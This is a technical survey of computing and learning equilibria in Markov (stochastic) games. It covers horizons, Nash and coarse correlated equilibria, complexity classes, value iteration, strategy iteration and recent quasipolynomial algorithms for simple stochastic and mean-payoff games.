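# Computing Nash equilibria in Markov games and learning them from fixed datasets

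## Markov games, equilibria and what it means to solve one

A Markov game, also called a stochastic game, is a mathematical model of several players who act repeatedly in a shared environment that their actions change. At each step, every player sees the game's current state and picks an action, and the combination of actions determines each player's reward and the probability of each possible next state. *Stochastic Games* (Shapley, 1953) introduced the model for two players with opposed interests, and *Stochastic games* (Solan and Vieille, 2015) describes it as the first general dynamic model of a game. In *Equilibrium in a Stochastic n-Person Game*, Fink (1964) had in mind firms competing for a market. Today the model is the usual foundation for multi-agent reinforcement learning, in which several agents learn by trial and error in the same environment.

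A Markov game with one player is a Markov decision process, the standard model of planning under uncertainty, and one with a single state and a single step is a matrix game. Solving a Markov game usually means finding an equilibrium, a way of playing in which no player can gain by changing only their own strategy. How hard this is depends heavily on details of the definitions that are easy to leave unstated.

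### The model and its horizons

A Markov game with $m$ players consists of

- a finite set $\mathcal{S}$ of states and a probability distribution $\mu$ over starting states;
- a finite set $\mathcal{A}_i$ of actions for each player $i$, where $\boldsymbol{a} = (a_1, \dots, a_m)$ denotes a joint action;
- a reward $r_i(s, \boldsymbol{a})$ for each player, state and joint action;
- transition probabilities $P(s' \mid s, \boldsymbol{a})$ for the next state;
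- a horizon, meaning a rule for how long play lasts and how rewards add up.

The game is zero-sum if the players' rewards always add to zero, and general-sum if there is no such restriction. It is turn-based if only one player has a real choice in each state. Some papers call turn-based games "perfect information" games.

A small example game has two states, Open and Closed. In Open, player 1 chooses Hold or Grab while player 2 chooses Guard or Rest. Hold earns player 1 a reward of 0.4, and the game stays in Open. Grab earns 1 if player 2 rests, and the game also stays in Open. If player 2 guards, Grab earns nothing and the game moves to Closed, where it stays forever with no further rewards. Player 2 loses whatever player 1 earns, so the game is zero-sum. Suppose for now that player 2 guards with probability 1/2.

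In the finite-horizon form, play lasts $H$ steps and each player's payoff is the sum of their rewards. With one step left, Grab is better for player 1, since it earns 0.5 on average and Hold earns 0.4. With two steps left, Hold followed by Grab earns 0.4 + 0.5 = 0.9, while Grab followed by Grab earns 0.5 + ½ · 0.5 = 0.75. Player 1 should therefore hold until the last step and then grab.

In the discounted form, play never ends, but a reward at step $h$ is multiplied by $\gamma^{h-1}$, for a discount factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1. One can also read $\gamma$ as the probability that the game continues after each step, which is close to how Shapley set up the model. At $\gamma = 0.9$, holding for ever is worth 0.4/(1 − 0.9) = 4. Grabbing for ever is worth $V$, where $V = 0.5 + 0.9 \cdot \tfrac12 V$, so $V$ is about 0.91. Holding is better for player 1 whenever $\gamma$ is above one third, and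 grabbing is better below that.

The mean-payoff form has no discount. Lu, Xiao and Fang (2026), in *A Polynomial Algorithm for Stochastic Mean-Payoff Games*, write the payoff of an infinite play as

$$\liminf_{T \to \infty} \frac{1}{T} \sum_{h=0}^{T-1} r_h ,$$

where $r_h$ is the reward at step $h$, and the players optimise its expectation. No finite stretch of play affects this quantity. Holding for ever has a mean payoff of 0.4 and grabbing for ever has a mean payoff of 0, because sooner or later player 2 guards.

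### Policies, values and best responses

A policy is a rule for choosing actions, possibly at random. A stationary policy depends only on the current state. A nonstationary policy may also depend on the step number, like "hold until the last step, then grab". Both are Markov policies, since neither depends on how play reached the current state. A history-dependent policy may use everything that has happened so far. Ding (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning*, writes it as a map from $(s_1, a_1, r_1, \dots, s_h)$ to action probabilities. History-dependent policies can include threats, such as cooperating until somebody defects and then punishing that player forever.

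Nonstationary policies for an infinite-horizon game would take infinite space to write down. In a discounted game this is a minor problem, because late rewards add little to the total. Daskalakis, Golowich and Zhang (2022), in *The Complexity of Markov Equilibrium in Stochastic Games*, truncate the game after $H = \log(1/\epsilon)/(1-\gamma)$ steps and lose at most about $\epsilon$. For $\gamma = 0.99$ and $\epsilon = 0.01$, $H$ is about 460 steps.

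The value function of player $i$ gives the expected payoff from each state when everyone follows a joint policy $\pi$. In the discounted form,

$$V_i^{\pi}(s) = (1-\gamma)\, \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{h=1}^{\infty} \gamma^{h-1} r_i(s_h, \boldsymbol{a}_h) \,\Big|\, s_1 = s\Big].$$

The factor $1-\gamma$ keeps values on the same scale as single rewards, so holding for ever in the example is worth 0.4 instead of 4. For a stationary policy the values also satisfy the Bellman equation, which splits them into the present step and the rest:

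$$V_i^{\pi}(s) = \mathbb{E}_{\boldsymbol{a} \sim \pi(s)}\Big[(1-\gamma)\, r_i(s, \boldsymbol{a}) + \gamma \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s, \boldsymbol{a})\, V_i^{\pi}(s')\Big].$$

*On the complexity of computing Markov perfect equilibrium in general-sum stochastic games* (Deng, Li and colleagues, 2022) leaves out the factor $1-\gamma$, so its payoffs and errors are larger by a factor of $1/(1-\gamma)$. At $\gamma = 0.99$, an error of 0.01 with the factor is an error of 1 without it, so two accuracy guarantees can be compared only once they are on the same scale.

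A best response for player $i$ is a policy that maximises $V_i$ while the other players' policies, written $\pi_{-i}$, stay fixed. If those policies are stationary, the other players behave like part of the environment. Averaging over their random choices gives a reward and a transition rule that depend only on the state and on player $i$'s own action:

$$\bar r_i(s, a_i) = \mathbb{E}_{a_{-i} \sim \pi_{-i}(s)}\big[r_i(s, a_i, a_{-i})\big], \qquad \bar P(s' \mid s, a_i) = \mathbb{E}_{a_{-i} \sim \pi_{-i}(s)}\big[P(s' \mid s, a_i, a_{-i})\big].$$

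This is a Markov decision process. The calculations for player 1 above used this reduction, replacing player 2 with 0.5 (the average reward of Grab) and ½ (its chance of staying in Open). The reduction also works for nonstationary opponents if the state includes the step number.

Linear programming finds a best response to fixed Markov opponents in polynomial time. Since a Markov decision process always has an optimal policy that is Markov and deterministic, a player facing such opponents gains nothing from remembering the past or from randomising. An equilibrium in Markov policies therefore remains an equilibrium when players may deviate to history-dependent policies. These results require the opponents' policies to stay fixed. Garrido-Merchán (2026), in *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?*, stresses that the reduction to a Markov decision process is correct in that case but false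 for a training run in which all the agents change at once.

### Nash and coarse correlated equilibrium

Write $V_i^{\dagger, \pi_{-i}}$ for the value of player $i$'s best response to $\pi_{-i}$, and $V_i(\mu)$ for a value averaged over the starting distribution. The most that any player could gain by deviating alone from $\pi$ is

$$\mathrm{Gap}(\pi) = \max_{i} \big\{ V_i^{\dagger, \pi_{-i}}(\mu) - V_i^{\pi}(\mu) \big\}.$$

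If the players randomise independently, this is the Nash gap, and $\pi$ is a Nash equilibrium exactly when the gap is zero. An $\epsilon$-Nash equilibrium is a policy profile whose gap is at most $\epsilon$.

For two-player zero-sum games it is more convenient to add the two players' gains. With $V$ for player 1's value, the sum is

$$\max_{\pi_1'} V^{\pi_1', \pi_2}(\mu) - \min_{\pi_2'} V^{\pi_1, \pi_2'}(\mu).$$

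In the Open/Closed game with $\gamma = 0.9$, starting in Open, suppose player 1 always grabs and player 2 guards half the time. Player 1 earns 0.091 but could earn 0.4 by holding, a gain of 0.309. Player 2 could reduce player 1's value to zero by always guarding, a gain of 0.091. The gap is the sum of these gains, 0.4. If player 1 holds instead, neither player can gain by changing policy, so the pair of policies is a Nash equilibrium.

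A coarse correlated equilibrium (CCE) does not require the players to randomize independently. $\pi(s)$ may be any distribution over joint actions, which the players carry out using a shared random signal. The formula for the gap stays the same, except that $\pi_{-i}$ is now the other players' marginal of the joint distribution, and $\pi$ is an $\epsilon$-CCE if the gap is at most $\epsilon$. A player who deviates ignores the signal and plays their own policy against $\pi_{-i}$. Every Nash equilibrium is a CCE, but there are many more CCEs.

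A one-step game shows how a CCE differs from a Nash equilibrium. Two players each choose A or B. If both choose A they earn 2 and 1, if both choose B they earn 1 and 2, and otherwise they earn nothing. If a public coin decides between "both A" and "both B", each player earns 1.5 on average. A player who ignores the coin earns at most 1, so this is a CCE with a gap of −0.5, whereas a Nash gap is never negative. Without the coin, each player can still choose A or B with equal probability, but their choices are now independent. The average payoff falls to 0.75 and either player could gain 0.25 by deviating, so a CCE is no substitute for a Nash equilibrium when the players have no shared signal.

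All these gaps average over starting states, and an average can hide a lot. Let the Open/Closed game start in Closed with probability 0.99. Player 1's mistake of always grabbing now costs only about 0.003 on average, though it still costs 0.309 whenever play starts in Open. A perfect equilibrium rules this out by requiring the condition at every state:

$$\max_{i,\, s} \big\{ V_i^{\dagger, \pi_{-i}}(s) - V_i^{\pi}(s) \big\} \le \epsilon .$$

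Economists call a perfect Nash equilibrium in Markov policies a Markov perfect equilibrium. Another advantage of it, according to Deng and colleagues, is that it never relies on threats a player would not want to carry out.

### Which equilibria exist

Shapley proved that every two-player zero-sum discounted game has a value, and that both players have stationary policies that secure it. If the game is also turn-based, those policies can be deterministic. Fink proved that every finite discounted game, with any finite number of players and unrestricted rewards, has a stationary Nash equilibrium. This is an equilibrium from every starting state, and the players may have different discount factors. Takahashi (1964), in *Equilibrium Points of Stochastic Non-Cooperative n-Person Games*, allowed infinitely many actions, provided that the action sets are compact, rewards and transition probabilities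 vary continuously with the actions, and the chance of the game stopping never falls below some positive number.

With general-sum rewards, a stationary equilibrium can require randomisation even in turn-based games. Hansen and Nie (2025), in *On the Complexity of Stationary Nash Equilibria*, recall an example by Zinkevich, Greenwald and Littman in which each of two players controls one state with two actions, and the only stationary equilibrium is mixed.

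Finite-horizon games are simpler. One finds an equilibrium of the matrix game in each state at the last step, adds the resulting values to the rewards of the step before, and repeats. This gives a nonstationary equilibrium that holds from every state. Mean-payoff games are harder. Mertens and Neyman (1982) proved in *Stochastic games have a value* that finite two-player zero-sum games without discounting have a value. Stationary policies that secure this value exist under extra conditions. Two examples are turn-based play and the ergodicity assumption in Encyclopedia of Mathematics' *Stochastic game*, which requires, roughly, that play keeps mixing through the states whatever stationary policies the players use.

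### The vocabulary of difficulty

None of these theorems guarantees that the equilibrium can be found quickly. An algorithm runs in polynomial time if its running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the length of the input in bits. For a Markov game, the input is the whole table of rewards and probabilities, which is very large when there are many players. For example, ten players with three actions each have 59,049 joint actions in every state.

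NP is the class of yes/no questions for which every "yes" has a short proof that a computer can check in polynomial time, and coNP is the class for which every "no" has one. One question in both classes is whether player 1 can secure at least a given amount $v$ in a turn-based zero-sum discounted game. A deterministic stationary policy for player 1 can prove a "yes", because fixing it leaves player 2 with a Markov decision process that is easy to solve. A policy for player 2 can prove a "no" in the same way. The NP-complete problems are the hardest in NP, and researchers usually argue that a problem has no fast algorithm by showing that it is NP-hard.

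For finding an equilibrium, that yardstick does not fit. The yes/no version, "does this game have an equilibrium?", always has the answer yes. One might still hope to show that the search is NP-hard, by a translation that turns any logical formula into a game and any equilibrium of the game into either a satisfying assignment or the verdict "none exists". But consider a formula with no satisfying assignment. Any equilibrium of its game would lead to the verdict "none exists", and anyone could check the equilibrium and rerun the translation. The equilibrium would be a short proof of unsatisfiability. Every unsatisfiable formula would then have such a proof, so NP would equal coNP, which few complexity theorists believe. (The argument needs equilibria that are short to write and easy to check, which holds for approximate equilibria and for exact ones in two-player matrix games.)

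Finding a particular equilibrium can be NP-hard. *FIXP-Completeness in Second-Price Auctions* (Shimizu, 2026) studies online advertising auctions in which bidders with budgets scale their bids up or down. It reports that finding the equilibrium with the highest revenue is NP-hard, while finding any one equilibrium is complete for the complexity class PPAD.

PPAD is a class of search problems in which a solution must exist because a line that starts somewhere has to end somewhere. The problem that defines the class uses a directed graph with exponentially many vertices, each with at most one edge in and one edge out. Two small programs compute the successor and predecessor of any vertex. Given a vertex where one line starts, the task is to find another vertex where a line starts or ends. One must exist, but following the line may take exponentially many steps. Finding a Nash equilibrium of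 a two-player matrix game is PPAD-complete, meaning it is as hard as any problem in the class, and no polynomial-time algorithm is known for PPAD-complete problems. Part of the evidence that none exists comes from cryptography. Batziou, Hollender and colleagues (2026), in *No Polynomial-Time Algorithm For Tarski Fixed Points Unless Cryptographic Assumptions Fail*, survey a decade of proofs that PPAD is hard if standard cryptographic schemes are secure, including schemes based on the lattice problem Learning with Errors.

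UEOPL (for "unique end of potential line") is a smaller class, for problems whose solution is unique. There is one line, and a third program assigns each vertex a number that rises along the line. Since nobody can tell from the programs alone that there is only one line, the definition also accepts evidence of a second line, or of a drop in the numbers, as an answer. A typical problem in UEOPL is finding the fixed point of a contraction, a map that always brings points closer together. The values of a discounted zero-sum game are such a fixed point. UEOPL is probably easier than PPAD, but it may still be hard. Batziou and colleagues point out that the cryptographic results also apply to it.

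FIXP is the class of problems that ask for an exact solution of $x = F(x)$, where $F$ is a continuous map built from arithmetic operations, maximum and minimum. Solutions can be irrational even for a single equation. For example, $x = 1/(1+x)$ has the solution $(\sqrt5 - 1)/2$ between 0 and 1. Shimizu proved that solving systems built from only $1/(1+x)$ and truncated linear functions is as hard as any problem in FIXP. If $F$ is restricted to piecewise linear maps, rational solutions exist and the class becomes PPAD. Computing an exact Nash equilibrium of a matrix game with three or more players is FIXP-complete, and some of these games have only irrational equilibria.

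The square-root-sum problem shows more directly how hard it is to work with exact numbers. Given positive integers $a_1, \dots, a_n$ and $k$, the problem is to decide whether $\sqrt{a_1} + \dots + \sqrt{a_n}$ is at most $k$. The sum may agree with $k$ to very many digits, and nobody has a good bound on how many. Exact equality is easy to recognise because it requires every $a_i$ to be a perfect square. *Square-root comparison, Turnpike, and exact semidefinite feasibility* (Elder, 2026) shows that the problem would have a polynomial-time algorithm if polynomially many digits were always enough to separate the two sides, and lists finding such an algorithm as a longstanding open problem as of November 2026. The upper bounds in *∃ℝ ⊆ CH* (2026) still lie in the counting hierarchy, a family of complexity classes that contains NP and, most researchers think, much more. If an equilibrium problem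 is square-root-sum-hard, a fast exact algorithm for it would also solve the square-root-sum problem quickly. Such a hardness result does not apply to approximate equilibria.

### Access to the game

So far, the player looking for an equilibrium has had a full model of the game, including all rewards and transition probabilities, and has needed only computation to find one. Garrido-Merchán calls this planning, as opposed to learning from samples, and warns that a method valid for planning may be useless for learning.

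A learner without a model of the game may still be able to play it. In the interactive setting of Daskalakis and colleagues, the learner repeatedly picks a joint policy, runs it from a random starting state and records what happens. Sample complexity, the number of observed transitions or episodes needed to reach a given gap with high probability, matters alongside running time. The learner also has to reach the informative states by playing. Perfect equilibria therefore can't be learned in general in this setting, even when they are easy to compute from a model, because the learner can't find out what to do in states that play never visits. A simulator removes this obstacle by returning a sampled reward and next state for any state and joint action.

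The last kind of access is a fixed dataset of states, joint actions, rewards and next states that somebody else collected. In this setting, called offline learning, the learner cannot collect more data, so what it can learn depends on which deviations the dataset covers. Deng and colleagues use "offline" differently, for a learner who controls all the players centrally and still draws samples from the game.

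### What to fix before starting

A request to "solve this Markov game" becomes a definite problem only after six choices.

- Number of players. Hansen and Nie proved that a two-player turn-based discounted game with rational data always has a rational stationary equilibrium, and built three-player games whose only stationary equilibrium is irrational.
- Reward structure. Linear programming solves zero-sum matrix games with two players, while general-sum ones are PPAD-complete.
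- Horizon: finite, discounted or mean-payoff, and for discounted games how close $\gamma$ is to 1.
- Kind of policy, which includes whether the players share a random signal and whether the equilibrium must hold from every state.
- Accuracy: an exact equilibrium, a gap that shrinks as the game grows, or a fixed gap such as 0.01, together with the scale of the values.
- Access: a model, a simulator, interaction or a dataset.

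Changing one of these can change the answer. One example is computing a perfect CCE, to within some small constant gap, in a two-player, turn-based, general-sum game with $\gamma = 0.9$ and a full model. Daskalakis and colleagues proved that this is PPAD-hard in general if the policy has to be stationary. If the policy can also depend on the step number, the problem can be solved in polynomial time. For a gap of about 0.01, an algorithm can cut play off after about 46 steps and work backwards from the end. In each state only one player has a choice, and the values of the following step are already known, so the algorithm picks that player's best action. The resulting policy is an approximate Nash equilibrium, which needs no shared signal.

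## Computing equilibria of two-player zero-sum games

Working backwards is easy in a turn-based game because only one player has a decision to make in each state. When both players choose at once, each state contains a matrix game, and working backwards requires a single value for that game. Zero-sum matrix games have such a value because all equilibria of a given game give player 1 the same payoff. This payoff is called the value of the game and can be computed with a linear program.

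We call player 1 Max and player 2 Min. Rewards are those Max receives, and they have magnitude at most 1 unless an example specifies otherwise. We do not multiply values by $1-\gamma$, so they can be as large as $1/(1-\gamma)$.

### Shapley's operator

Suppose $v(s)$ is an estimate of what the game is worth from each state $s$. The decision in state $s$ then amounts to a matrix game with entries

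$$M_s(v)[a,b] = r(s,a,b) + \gamma \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a,b)\, v(s').$$

Shapley's operator $T$ solves this matrix game in every state and replaces the estimate with the results:

$$(Tv)(s) = \mathrm{val}\, M_s(v) = \max_{x} \min_{b} \sum_a x_a\, M_s(v)[a,b],$$

where $x$ ranges over Max's probability distributions on actions. Applying $T$ again and again from $v = 0$ is value iteration. After $k$ rounds it holds the values of the game cut off after $k$ steps.

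The estimates converge because $T$ brings any two of them closer together. If every entry of a matrix game changes by at most $\delta$, its value changes by at most $\delta$, since each player can keep the old optimal strategy and lose no more than that. Now take two estimates $v$ and $w$ that differ by at most $\delta$ in every state. They enter the matrices only through an average multiplied by $\gamma$, so the entries differ by at most $\gamma\delta$. Therefore

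$$\|Tv - Tw\|_\infty \le \gamma\, \|v - w\|_\infty ,$$

where the norm is the largest difference in any state. A map with this property has exactly one fixed point $v^*$. If both players use optimal strategies of the matrix games $M_s(v^*)$, each secures $v^*$ from every state whatever the other does, so these strategies form a stationary Nash equilibrium.

The number of rounds follows directly. Starting from zero, the error is at most $1/(1-\gamma)$, and after $k$ rounds it is at most $\gamma^k/(1-\gamma)$. Since $\ln(1/\gamma) \ge 1-\gamma$, the error is below $\epsilon$ once

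$$k \ge \frac{1}{1-\gamma} \ln \frac{1}{\epsilon(1-\gamma)} .$$

At $\gamma = 0.99$ and $\epsilon = 0.01$ this is about 920 rounds, with one small linear program per state in each round.

A policy can have a larger error than the values used to compute it. If $v$ is within $\epsilon$ of $v^*$ and Max plays optimally in the matrix games $M_s(v)$, Max can fall short of $v^*$ by up to $2\gamma\epsilon/(1-\gamma)$. This bound is $198\epsilon$ at $\gamma = 0.99$, so the stopping threshold should be derived from the largest Nash gap the players can tolerate. Learning algorithms apply the same operator with estimated transition probabilities, and pessimistic value iteration also subtracts a penalty where data are scarce.

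### A game that repeats or stops

The following game has one state, two actions for each player and $\gamma = 1/2$. If both players pick action 1, Max gets 1 and play ends. If both pick action 2, Max gets 1 and play repeats. If they pick different actions, Max gets 0 and play ends. When another round is worth $v$, the matrix game is

| | Min picks 1 | Min picks 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Max picks 1 | 1 | 0 |
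| Max picks 2 | 0 | $1 + v/2$ |

Max wants a mixture that earns the same against both of Min's actions. If Max picks action 1 with probability $x$, this requires $x = (1-x)(1 + v/2)$, and Max then earns exactly $x$. So the value must satisfy

$$v = \frac{1 + v/2}{2 + v/2} .$$

Starting from 0, value iteration gives 0.5, 0.5556, 0.5610, 0.5615. Multiplying out the equation gives $v^2 + 3v - 2 = 0$, whose positive root is $v = (\sqrt{17} - 3)/2$, about 0.5616. In equilibrium, both players pick action 1 with probability $v$.

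The contraction bound guarantees only that the error halves in each round, which would mean 11 rounds for an error of 0.001. Three are enough here because the error actually falls to about a tenth of its previous value each time. Play continues only when both players pick action 2, which happens with probability $0.4384^2 \approx 0.192$ under equilibrium play. Multiplying this by the discount gives the observed rate of 0.096. The general bound is looser because it also covers games in which play always continues.

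### Exact values and square roots

All the numbers in that game's description are rational, but its value and equilibrium probabilities are irrational. An algorithm can therefore approximate them to any number of digits but cannot write them as fractions. A variation of the game shows why it is also hard to find a fast exact algorithm for yes/no questions, such as whether the value is at least 0.56155.

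Take a positive integer $a$, let $c$ be $\sqrt a$ rounded down, and let $u = (a-1)/c$. Keep $\gamma = 1/2$, and again let play repeat only if both players pick action 2, but change the rewards so that the matrix game becomes

$$\begin{pmatrix} c+1 & 1 \\[2pt] \tfrac12(c+u) & \tfrac12(1+u) + \tfrac12 v \end{pmatrix}.$$

The game's fixed-point equation simplifies to $v^2 = a$, so its value is $\sqrt a$. For $a = 2$, Max gets 2 if both players pick action 1 and 1 otherwise.

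We can build one such game for each of the integers $a_1, \dots, a_n$ and add a starting state that leads to each game with probability $1/n$. The starting state is worth $(\sqrt{a_1} + \dots + \sqrt{a_n})/2n$. Comparing the values of such games with rational thresholds therefore solves the square-root-sum problem, so deciding exact values in simultaneous-move games is square-root-sum-hard. *The Computational Complexity of Concurrent Stochastic Games* (Asadi and Chatterjee, 2026) attributes the corresponding result for reachability games, where Max wants to reach a target state, to Etessami and Yannakakis (2008).

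The problem's difficulty is also bounded from above, since computing the exact values is in FIXP. A short proof treats the value of every state and both players' mixed strategies as unknowns and updates them all together. The strategies move towards actions that would have done better, using the formula from Nash's existence proof, and $v(s)$ moves to what the current strategies earn in $M_s(v)$. These updates use only arithmetic and maxima. At a fixed point of the updates, the strategies are optimal in every matrix game $M_s(v)$, so $v$ is the fixed point of Shapley's operator.

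The UEOPL bound applies to approximating the values. Shapley's operator is a contraction, and it is also monotone because raising the estimates never lowers the matrix entries or the resulting values. According to *A Quasipolynomial Algorithm for ℓ∞ Contractions* (Soleymani and Farina, 2026), Batziou, Fearnley, Gordon, Mehta and Savani showed in 2025 that finding approximate fixed points of monotone contractions is in UEOPL, and therefore so is approximating the values of Shapley's games.

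### Strategy iteration

Turn-based games have rational values because some pair of deterministic stationary policies is optimal, and once both policies are fixed, the values solve a system of linear equations with rational coefficients. Strategy iteration searches directly among deterministic stationary policies.

1. Start with any deterministic stationary policy $\sigma$ for Max.
2. Compute Min's best response, which means solving a Markov decision process. Let $v^\sigma$ be the resulting values. They are what $\sigma$ guarantees.
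3. In each of Max's states, look for the action with the largest $r + \gamma \sum P v^\sigma$, and switch to it if it beats the current action.
4. Stop when no state has a better action. Otherwise return to step 2.

The guarantees never decrease from one round to the next, so no policy repeats and the procedure must end. When it ends, $v^\sigma$ is a fixed point of Shapley's operator and $\sigma$ is optimal. Each round also improves $v^\sigma$ at least as much as one round of value iteration would, so the largest shortfall from $v^*$ is multiplied by at most $\gamma$.

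Finiteness alone is a weak guarantee, because 100 states with two actions each allow $2^{100}$ policies. In 2013 Hansen, Miltersen and Zwick proved a far better bound for games whose discount factor stays constant. With $n$ states and $m$ actions in total, the algorithm stops after

$$O\!\left(\frac{m}{1-\gamma} \log \frac{n}{1-\gamma}\right)$$

rounds. Strongly polynomial means that the number of arithmetic operations depends on the numbers of states and actions and not on how many digits the rewards and probabilities have. Chatterjee, Luo and colleagues (2026) have since improved the rate for a fixed discount factor by a logarithmic factor.

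Such a bound holds because bad actions drop out permanently. Define the regret of an action as the loss from taking it once and playing optimally afterwards. Let $E$ be the largest shortfall of Max's current policy in any state. That shortfall is at most a discounted sum of regrets, so some action in the policy has a regret of at least $(1-\gamma)E$. Any policy that uses this action falls short by at least its regret. After $k$ more rounds, where $\gamma^k < 1-\gamma$, the shortfall is below $(1-\gamma)E$, and from then on the action cannot appear again. This takes 22 rounds at $\gamma = 0.9$ and 459 at $\gamma = 0.99$. Multiplying $k$ by the number of Max's actions gives a bound on the total number of rounds.

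These results require $\gamma$ to be fixed. If $\gamma$ is part of the input, the bounds for strategy iteration and value iteration are both exponential in the input length. For example, $\gamma = 1 - 2^{-50}$ takes about 50 bits to write, but the bound for strategy iteration becomes roughly $4 \times 10^{16}$ rounds per action. A discounted Markov decision process is a linear program, and Huiberts, in *The poly Hirsch conjecture is solved! And strongly poly LP!*, describes OpenAI's strongly polynomial algorithm for linear programming from late November 2026, so computing Min's best response in each round takes strongly polynomial time for any discount factor. However, Friedmann constructed games on which strategy iteration takes exponentially many rounds.

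Games that make strategy iteration slow seem to need finely tuned rewards. Loff and Skomra proved in 2024 that, for deterministic games on a restricted class of graphs, strategy iteration takes polynomial time on average when small random noise is added to the rewards. According to Soleymani and Farina, *Algorithms with Smoothed Polynomial-Time Complexity for Deterministic Discounted-sum and Mean-payoff Games* (2026) removes the restriction on the graph. These results help explain why strategy iteration is rarely slow in practice.

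### Simple stochastic games and mean-payoff games

Discount factors extremely close to 1 arise naturally from games without a discount. The standard example is the simple stochastic game, which Condon introduced to complexity theory in *The complexity of stochastic games* (1992). *Faster Algorithm for Turn-based Stochastic Games with Bounded Treewidth* (Chatterjee, Meggendorfer and colleagues) describes it as a game in which a token moves along the edges of a graph. Max chooses the edge at some vertices, Min chooses it at others, and it is selected at random at the rest. Max wants to maximise the probability of reaching a target, and Min wants to minimise it.

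Without a discount, the value equations may not determine the values. Suppose Max, at vertex A, can move to B or take a gamble that reaches the target with probability 0.3. Min, at B, can move back to A or on to the target. The equations are $v_A = \max(v_B, 0.3)$ and $v_B = \min(v_A, 1)$, and setting both values to any one number from 0.3 to 1 solves them. The true value is 0.3 at both vertices, because play that circles between A and B forever never reaches the target. If every move also has a tiny probability of ending the game with nothing for Max, the equations have only one solution, which is very near the true one. This change is equivalent to using a discount factor slightly below 1.

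A game with $n$ vertices may need a stopping probability $1-\gamma$ of about $2^{-n}$ or smaller. For example, suppose the token reaches the target only after $n$ heads in a row and goes back to the start after any tail. It arrives with certainty, but takes $2^{n+1} - 2$ tosses on average, which is over two million for $n = 20$. Unless the stopping probability is far below one in two million, the game will usually stop before the token arrives, and the path will seem to be worth almost nothing. Writing down such a small probability takes only about $n$ bits, but value iteration then needs exponentially many rounds.

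Mean-payoff games lead to discount factors close to 1 as well. If there are no chance vertices and both players use stationary policies, play eventually repeats one cycle, and the payoff is that cycle's average reward. With $n$ vertices and integer rewards of absolute value at most $R$, two different averages differ by at least $1/n^2$, and the normalised discounted payoff differs from the average by at most about $2nR(1-\gamma)$. Discounting therefore preserves the order of the cycles if $1-\gamma$ is below roughly $1/(4n^3R)$, which is one in four million for ten vertices and rewards up to 1,000. The resulting running time is pseudo-polynomial, meaning polynomial in $R$ but exponential in its number of digits. Zwick and Paterson's *The complexity of mean payoff games on graphs* gives a pseudo-polynomial algorithm for these games and a polynomial-time reduction from them to simple stochastic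 games.

Gurvich and Miltersen (2008) proved in *On the computational complexity of solving stochastic mean-payoff games* that solving simple stochastic games is equivalent to solving mean-payoff games with chance vertices, whether or not the numbers are large. Andersson and Miltersen (2009) extended the equivalence to turn-based discounted games whose discount factor is given in binary as part of the input. A polynomial-time algorithm for any one of these problems would give polynomial-time algorithms for the others. Games without chance vertices reduce to these problems, but no reduction in the other direction is known.

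All of these problems, in their yes/no form, are in both NP and coNP, for the same reason as turn-based discounted games. Dorfman and Zwick (2026), in *Strategy recovery for Mean-Payoff Games is as hard as solving them*, explain how to check a pair of policies in a mean-payoff game without chance by computing a best response to each policy and seeing whether either player could do better. They also warn that knowing the values is not enough to read off optimal policies in a mean-payoff game, as it is in a discounted game. For example, if a vertex worth 1 has one loop that earns 1 and another that earns 0, both loops lead back to the same vertex, so comparing the values of successors cannot distinguish them. Even when an optimal policy for Min is known, finding one for Max is as hard as solving the game from scratch, because a best response to an optimal policy need not be optimal itself.

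### The algorithms of 2026

For three decades nobody found a polynomial-time algorithm for simple stochastic games. In 1995 Ludwig published a randomised subexponential algorithm, whose running time has an exponent that grows roughly as the square root of the number of vertices. The first deterministic algorithm of that speed appeared in 2026, and *A Decomposition Theorem and a Simple Algorithm for Contraction Fixed Points* (2026) credits it to Feodorov and Haslebacher.

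They and most of their successors work only with the contraction. Let $f$ be any map from a $d$-dimensional cube to itself that contracts in the largest-difference norm, with fixed point $x^*$. Value iteration moves from $x$ to $f(x)$, and when $\gamma$ is close to 1 it barely moves. But the direction of the move still gives information about where $x^*$ is. Because $f$ contracts, $f(x)$ differs from $x^*$ in every coordinate by less than the largest difference between $x$ and $x^*$. So in the coordinate where $x$ is furthest from $x^*$, the move is in the right direction. In the other coordinates the direction can be wrong, and we don't know which coordinate is furthest. Chen, Li and Yannakakis had already shown that polynomially many evaluations of $f$ are enough to locate $x^*$, but their method took exponential time to work out where to evaluate $f$ next.

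Soleymani and Farina reduced the running time to $(\log \frac{1}{(1-\gamma)\epsilon})^{O(\log^2 d)}$. Their algorithm keeps a cube that contains $x^*$. In each round, for every coordinate, it moves one of the two opposite faces inward by an eighth of the cube's side, so an accuracy of 0.001 takes 52 rounds regardless of the discount factor. Moving a face is safe unless $x^*$ lies within that distance of it, so the algorithm needs a label for each coordinate that is correct when $x^*$ is close to a face and can be arbitrary otherwise. To get labels, it sorts the coordinates by the side lengths of the current search box, splits them into two halves, solves the fixed-point problem on each half and combines the answers. These labels are reliable only when $x^*$ is extremely close to a face, so the algorithm combines many of them by boosting, a machine learning technique that turns weak predictors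 into a strong one by a weighted majority vote.

This gives quasipolynomial time for simple stochastic games and for approximating the values of simultaneous-move discounted games. Quasipolynomial means that the exponent in the running time grows like a power of the logarithm of the input length.

OpenAI reached quasipolynomial time for the turn-based games in the same month. Fortnow (2026) reports in *Open No More* that it released 722 manuscripts on open problems on the night of 6 October 2026. One of them, dated 5 October, is *Turn-based stochastic mean-payoff games in deterministic quasipolynomial time*. According to Lu and colleagues, its algorithm takes integer rewards written in binary and rational probabilities, and finds all vertices with a nonnegative value in $2^{O((\log(L+2))^2)}$ bit operations, where $L$ is the length of the input. This is about $L^{O(\log L)}$, so the exponent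 grows at most logarithmically with $L$. Soleymani and Farina say that the algorithm relies on the monotonicity of the value operator, while their own method does not. Monotonicity makes bounds easy to certify. In a discounted game, if applying the operator once does not lower an estimate anywhere, further applications will not lower it either. Since they converge to the true value, the estimate is a lower bound. The same argument in reverse certifies upper bounds. By the equivalences of Andersson and Miltersen, the OpenAI result also covers simple stochastic games and discounted games with discount factors written in binary.

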